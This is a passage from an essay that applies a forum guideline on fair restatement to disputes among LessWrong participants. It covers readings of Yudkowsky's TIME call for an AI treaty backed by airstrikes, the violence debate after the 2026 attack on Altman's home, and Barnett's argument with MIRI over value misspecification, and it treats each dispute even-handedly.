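One crux of the dispute is whether the author's account or the text itself settles what was said. Sabien is the best authority on what he meant, as Davis accepts, but not on what his words convey to other people. Habryka gives readers in general some say. He holds a commenter partly responsible if a substantial fraction of other commenters consistently take their comments to mean something they deny, although he admits that whole groups sometimes pretend to misunderstand.

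Davis now gives an author's own account more weight than he seemed to in his 2023 reply. He faults Habryka for quoting Achmiz's 2020 comment in the body of the announcement but only linking to the clarification in a footnote, and he supports his own reading with a private message from Achmiz. This is consistent with answering the text if "the text" includes what the author has said since.

Someone could get better evidence by showing readers new to the dispute the Fifth Guideline and the blunt man's speech, and asking whether he falls short of the guideline. So far, Achmiz and Arnold have said that Davis's reading of the guideline sounded about right, while gjm and the commenter who defended unproved accusations thought Davis had misunderstood it. Four readers are too few, especially as one is Davis's friend and another had already seen Sabien's accusation.

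The disagreement over whether strawmanning implies fault is partly about what the word means. Sabien's account of it in his post leaves out intent, but he also described Davis as "enthusiastically" leaping to "recalcitrant strawmanning", which sounds like blame. One commenter thought it inconsistent to oppose both strawmanning and unfounded claims about other people's minds, because an author can't see whether a misreading is deliberate. The commenter suggested it would be safer to say that someone keeps rephrasing arguments in ways that don't match what most readers understood.

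Davis may have changed his position on this too. In a 2026 footnote he defines strawmanning as describing a speaker as having said something they didn't, and he doesn't mention fault. Researchers could test whether the word "strawmanning" itself does harm by telling some critics "that isn't what I said" and others "you're strawmanning me", then counting how many in each group revise their summary.

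To find out who should do the interpretive labour, someone would have to time both sides of a sample of exchanges and record what effect the answers had. An hour spent answering a question may be worthwhile if the answer corrects the post for several hundred readers, but a waste if it satisfies only the person who asked. Counting discouraged authors would miss the mistakes that people found by asking questions, and Davis's story about the analogy omits the authors who gave up.

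Whether anyone can enforce the rule depends largely on how often impartial people agree about what counts as a violation. Two moderators agreed on the facts of the conflict between Sabien and Achmiz, but Vaniver guessed that Sabien would have wanted to appeal if one of them had judged it, and Achmiz if the other had. He was more hopeful about a jury, which might split 10–0 on some cases and 5–5 on others, though it would take ten times as much work as a single judge. Ten users could test how often people agree by independently comparing disputed summaries with the originals. If they mostly agreed, moderators could at least act on the clear cases. Frequent even splits would support Nesov's view.

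Even if jurors agreed, that would not show that enforcement was worth the effort. On that question, Sabien predicted that many of the valued contributors who had left LessWrong would have been more likely to stay if moderators had moved somewhat in his direction. He suggested asking about ten of them and said he would take it seriously if, say, five out of eight disagreed with him.

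## Two disputes about AI risk that turn on what was said

Sabien and Davis were arguing about the rules of a forum. People have misread one another in much the same way when arguing about whether AI could kill everyone, and two of those disputes left a long enough written record to test the Seventh Guideline on. None of the participants seems to have cited the guideline, so this is an outside analysis that they might well reject.

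### What Yudkowsky asked for in TIME

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI labs to spend six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Yudkowsky didn't sign. In an article for TIME, published on the same day as the letter, he wrote that the likeliest result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with international agreements, a ceiling on computing power and the tracking of every GPU sold. (GPUs are the chips on which companies train AI.)

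Two sentences near the end caused most of the trouble. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

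VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* turned this into a demand that the world "threaten to nuke countries" that won't stop their research. The article quotes both sentences further down, and neither contains such a threat. The headline is closer to what he wrote, since he did rank avoiding extinction by AI above avoiding nuclear war.

The phrase "nuclear exchange" doesn't specify who would fire first, so a reader has to decide that to find a nuclear threat in the article. Two days later, Yudkowsky clarified in an addendum that the allies would bomb the data centre with conventional weapons and should accept the risk that the other country would retaliate with nuclear ones. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and said that if he had meant otherwise, he would have written so very clearly.

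He also said that a plain reading made this obvious to anybody who hadn't already been lied to about the article. That is doubtful, because one LessWrong user wrote that Yudkowsky had advocated nuclear strikes, then reread the article and withdrew the claim, saying he had misremembered it. Seeing the original words again corrected the mistake, as it usually did for the Lisbon students.

Another LessWrong user agreed that Yudkowsky had not called for first strikes, but still objected. He argued that bombing a country that never signed the agreement could provoke a nuclear reply, and he thought it made little difference whether the missiles were launched in the first strike or the second. Although he called the proposal "deranged", he followed the Seventh Guideline by quoting A, saying why he thought it led to B, and objecting to B.

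Yudkowsky can't answer that objection by pointing to his wording, and he accepted part of it. In the addendum, he agreed that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that threatening a non-signatory would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He argued that an alliance should announce such a policy well in advance, because wars start when one country misjudges what another will fight over.

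The remaining disagreement is about risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airstrike carries a 20% chance of a nuclear war that kills three billion people. The expected toll is 600 million deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the strike would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points to be worth it (0.6 ÷ 8 = 0.075). Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is the obvious outcome, could easily believe the strike would do that. One forum commenter put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century above 10%, but the chance that any single AI system trained in the next five years would cause one below 1%. On these figures, that commenter would have to oppose the strike.

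VICE also objected that an airstrike by the US on China, or by China on the US, would certainly start a war. This assumes the two countries are on opposite sides of the agreement, but Yudkowsky wanted both in it. VICE thought it absurd to expect one superpower to talk another out of AI research. That objection may be right, and it applies to the plan Yudkowsky actually proposed.

### Did he advocate violence?

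This restatement is harder to judge because people disagree about what "violence" means. Yudkowsky replied on 30 March that he had called for a law and a treaty. He admitted that both rest on force, since people who defy the law go to jail and police may shoot them if they try to escape. But someone who says "I don't endorse violence" does not ordinarily mean that the police should never use force, and he thought that ignoring the difference between lawful and unlawful force was a misuse of language.

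Some people who sympathise with Yudkowsky use the word "violence" anyway. Under the LessWrong copy of his article, a commenter who approved of his not mincing words argued that a police shooting can be legal, and even moral, and still be violent. The essay *You can't trust violence* (2026) rejects attacks on AI companies. It accepts that Yudkowsky called on the state to use violence, and defends this as about the most legitimate use of violence there could be.

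"He called on states to use violence" is therefore a fair summary. "He called for violence" is arguably true too, but most people who hear it will picture a man with a bomb. The critic creates this implicature, in Grice's sense, by leaving out who would use the force. Adding "by states, to enforce a treaty" would cancel it.

A similar omission makes "bombing datacenters" misleading. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky calls the phrase a fabricated quotation because he never used those words. When people protest that he pretty much said it, he answers that if it's worth lying about, it must be important. The phrase is false as a quotation. As a paraphrase, it gets the bombing right and leaves out that states would be doing it to enforce a ban. But people also drop qualifiers they think don't matter, and his critics told him they thought these didn't. Yudkowsky says only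 that some of them lied, and Sabien would presumably expect many of the rest to be sincere.

### After the attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported that, according to court documents, the accused had written about "our impending extinction". The case had not reached trial by July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

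Some people then argued that anyone who expects AI to cause extinction must support such attacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several of them in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). João Camargo wrote that if Altman and other leaders will probably cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". A user called phrygian argued that someone who had already called it moral to "nuke other countries" held views that justify any kind of violence. This apparently referred to Yudkowsky, and if so, the argument relied on the 2023 misreading.

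The prominent people who warn about extinction did not say this. Mowshowitz reports that almost all of them have condemned violence for years, apart from state force used to uphold the law. The accused had posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. None of them explicitly called for violence. Garry Tan, a technology investor, calls the accused a PauseAI member in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), but Mowshowitz says the accused had no formal role in the organisation and took part in none of its campaigns.

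Camargo's conclusion also doesn't follow from what they did say, because it needs two more premises: that killing executives would make extinction less likely, and that killing them would be right if it did. Mowshowitz rejects both and says that violence would be immoral even if it worked.

Yudkowsky focuses on whether violence would work. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if one AI company closed, its researchers would join other companies, which would also buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, since everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares this to a parent whose child has terminal cancer, who would gain nothing by killing puppies, however certain the diagnosis. Nate Soares, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good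 ones."

A commenter thought the puppy analogy would fail to persuade the people who most needed persuading. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI, and an attacker may believe that removing him would gain time. The commenter suggested that a man who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer is a closer analogy.

Others questioned the evidence that violence fails. One commenter had reviewed research on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another replied that successful movements play down the violence they used, and that nobody wants to publish a paper saying it helped. A third doubted that only states can use force legitimately, and said we shouldn't even hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. So at least one reader came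 close to the conclusion the leaders reject, though only by adding a premise about self-defence.

Some critics used the leaders' condemnations against them. Trey Goff told them to have "the courage of your convictions" or be quiet, as if a sincere believer would do anything, however immoral or futile. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the people who feared nuclear war after 1945, who worked for agreements to stop the weapons from spreading rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

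Yudkowsky doesn't restate his opponents very fairly either. He has them argue that a belief in extinction must be false because it might lead somebody to violence, and he calls this "deranged". That argument would be deranged, but the posts Mowshowitz collected mostly accuse believers of cowardice or insincerity instead. Yudkowsky may have had other people in mind, but he doesn't quote anyone making the argument in that form.

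The remaining charge concerns the effects of the warnings. Tan calls the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. In a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's words about a rogue data centre were violent rhetoric that had helped bring the moment about. Shapira replied that the words describe how any strictly enforced treaty must work. Both could be right, because an accurate description can still inflame somebody. The charge is a prediction about what a statement does in practice, so Tan and Alioto would need evidence about what moved the accused. He wrote about extinction, which is some evidence, but it doesn't show whether the warnings drove him to violence or whether he was already inclined to it and went looking for a cause.

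A person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said it was wrong to blame people who work on AI safety, but that others can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation takes continuous effort. Mowshowitz asks his own side to stop calling AI developers murderers, even if they think the word is accurate. He doesn't object to them saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, because he regards that as a claim about cause and effect. One reader objected that the accusation and the causal claim are hard to separate, since drunk drivers go to jail for deaths they didn't intend.

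If giving the warning is itself an offence, some heads of AI companies have committed it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* (2026) reports that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### What MIRI had claimed about human values

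The second dispute concerns older texts. In Yudkowsky's parable "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone wants to save their mother from a burning building, but wishes only for her to be further from its centre. A machine can grant that wish without saving her life. For years, MIRI's staff used such stories to explain why it would be hard to make an advanced AI do what people want.

GPT-4 usually understood what people wanted, and some readers concluded that MIRI had been wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett made a narrower claim, which depends on distinguishing three things.

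- An AI *understands* human values if it knows what people care about, for instance that you want your mother alive. It might still lie about this or stay silent.
- An *explicit function* for human values is something people can consult. They describe any outcome, and it tells them how good that outcome is. In principle, they could then give it to a machine as its goal.
- An AI *acts on* human values if they actually determine what it tries to bring about.

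Barnett argued that MIRI had expected trouble with the explicit function as well as with getting an AI to act on it. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and he thought it was on the way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those outcomes. He concluded that Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger should think alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend, is somewhat easier than they had thought.

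All three are on Sabien's list of unusually good communicators. Barnett thinks they all "flagrantly misinterpreted" him as saying that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand human values. He had written more than once in the post that he was not saying this, and the post now opens with a request that readers not take that claim from it.

They may have reached that conclusion through an inference that seemed too obvious to mention. If GPT-4's sensible answers count against something MIRI believed, then MIRI must have believed that AIs wouldn't give sensible answers. People who divide the problem into understanding and caring would naturally infer this. Barnett's disclaimer ruled out that reading, but they needed his middle category to see what he meant, and he spent much of the post explaining how it differed from understanding.

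Explaining it again in the comments partly worked. Bensinger thanked him and said he now saw better why this differed from an AI being good at language. But he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem, or that having one would solve much of it. Now that the misunderstanding of A was cleared up, they could argue about whether B followed from it.

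Barnett then quoted a page from Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment. The page describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory", and adds that this "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett conceded that his own function need only match an ordinary person's judgement, and he wasn't certain which problem "the whole problem" referred to, so the quotation answers Bensinger less directly than it seems to. If MIRI needed something close to perfect, GPT-4 had not supplied it. Barnett thought that standard unreasonable, and pointed out that in the parable Yudkowsky had asked only for the judgements "you would make".

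Another of his quotations supports both sides. In a 2017 research agenda, MIRI said designers must make a system pursue the intended goals, not just work out what they are, which is the position Bensinger says MIRI always held. In the next paragraph, MIRI called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine can read, which is the difficulty Barnett says MIRI has forgotten. MIRI proposed that machines learn values instead, and since GPT-4 learned what it knew from human writing, each side can claim that events proved it right.

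The weakest quotation comes from 2010, when someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Barnett offered this as "some support" for another user's claim that Yudkowsky had expected AIs to grasp human concepts only around the time they became superintelligent. Bensinger replied that being consistent with a claim is different from supporting it. A third person looked up the context and found a comparison with chess, where computers went from making legal moves to beating grandmasters in a few decades. On that reading, Yudkowsky was agreeing with a point about how fast AI would progress, not about alignment.

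The argument over quotations was also about whether authors have the last word on their old texts. MIRI's staff said they knew what they had believed, and Bensinger could draw on ten years of working with the other two. A reviewer of Barnett's post answered that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 would know what was in them better than someone who read them in 2008. That is a fair point about the words, but Bensinger was also making a claim about what his colleagues had thought.

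A year later, Barnett stood by the content but said he had been "too careless" with his language and that people had misread him in a predictable direction. He also thought it had been a mistake to reply within MIRI's framing, and he restated his main idea. Around 2015, he wrote, many people on LessWrong and elsewhere expected designers to give an AI a fixed goal, which it would pursue literally and disastrously. Language models mostly do what their users mean, so the worry does not fit them in that respect.

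This version is much easier to follow but harder to check, because "a common belief" has no author who could deny having written it. It also leaves open what MIRI's staff care about most, which is whether a far more capable system would keep doing what people mean. They think it wouldn't by default, and neither GPT-4 nor a parable about a burning building can show whether they are right.

Another reviewer called the post extremely important but badly executed, and suspected that its confrontational tone had kept the discussion from making progress. The reviewer preferred a series of dialogues by Zack Davis, in which an invented pessimist called Doomimir argues with an invented optimist called Simplicia. Using invented characters avoids misquoting real people, though readers who share the characters' views may still feel misrepresented.
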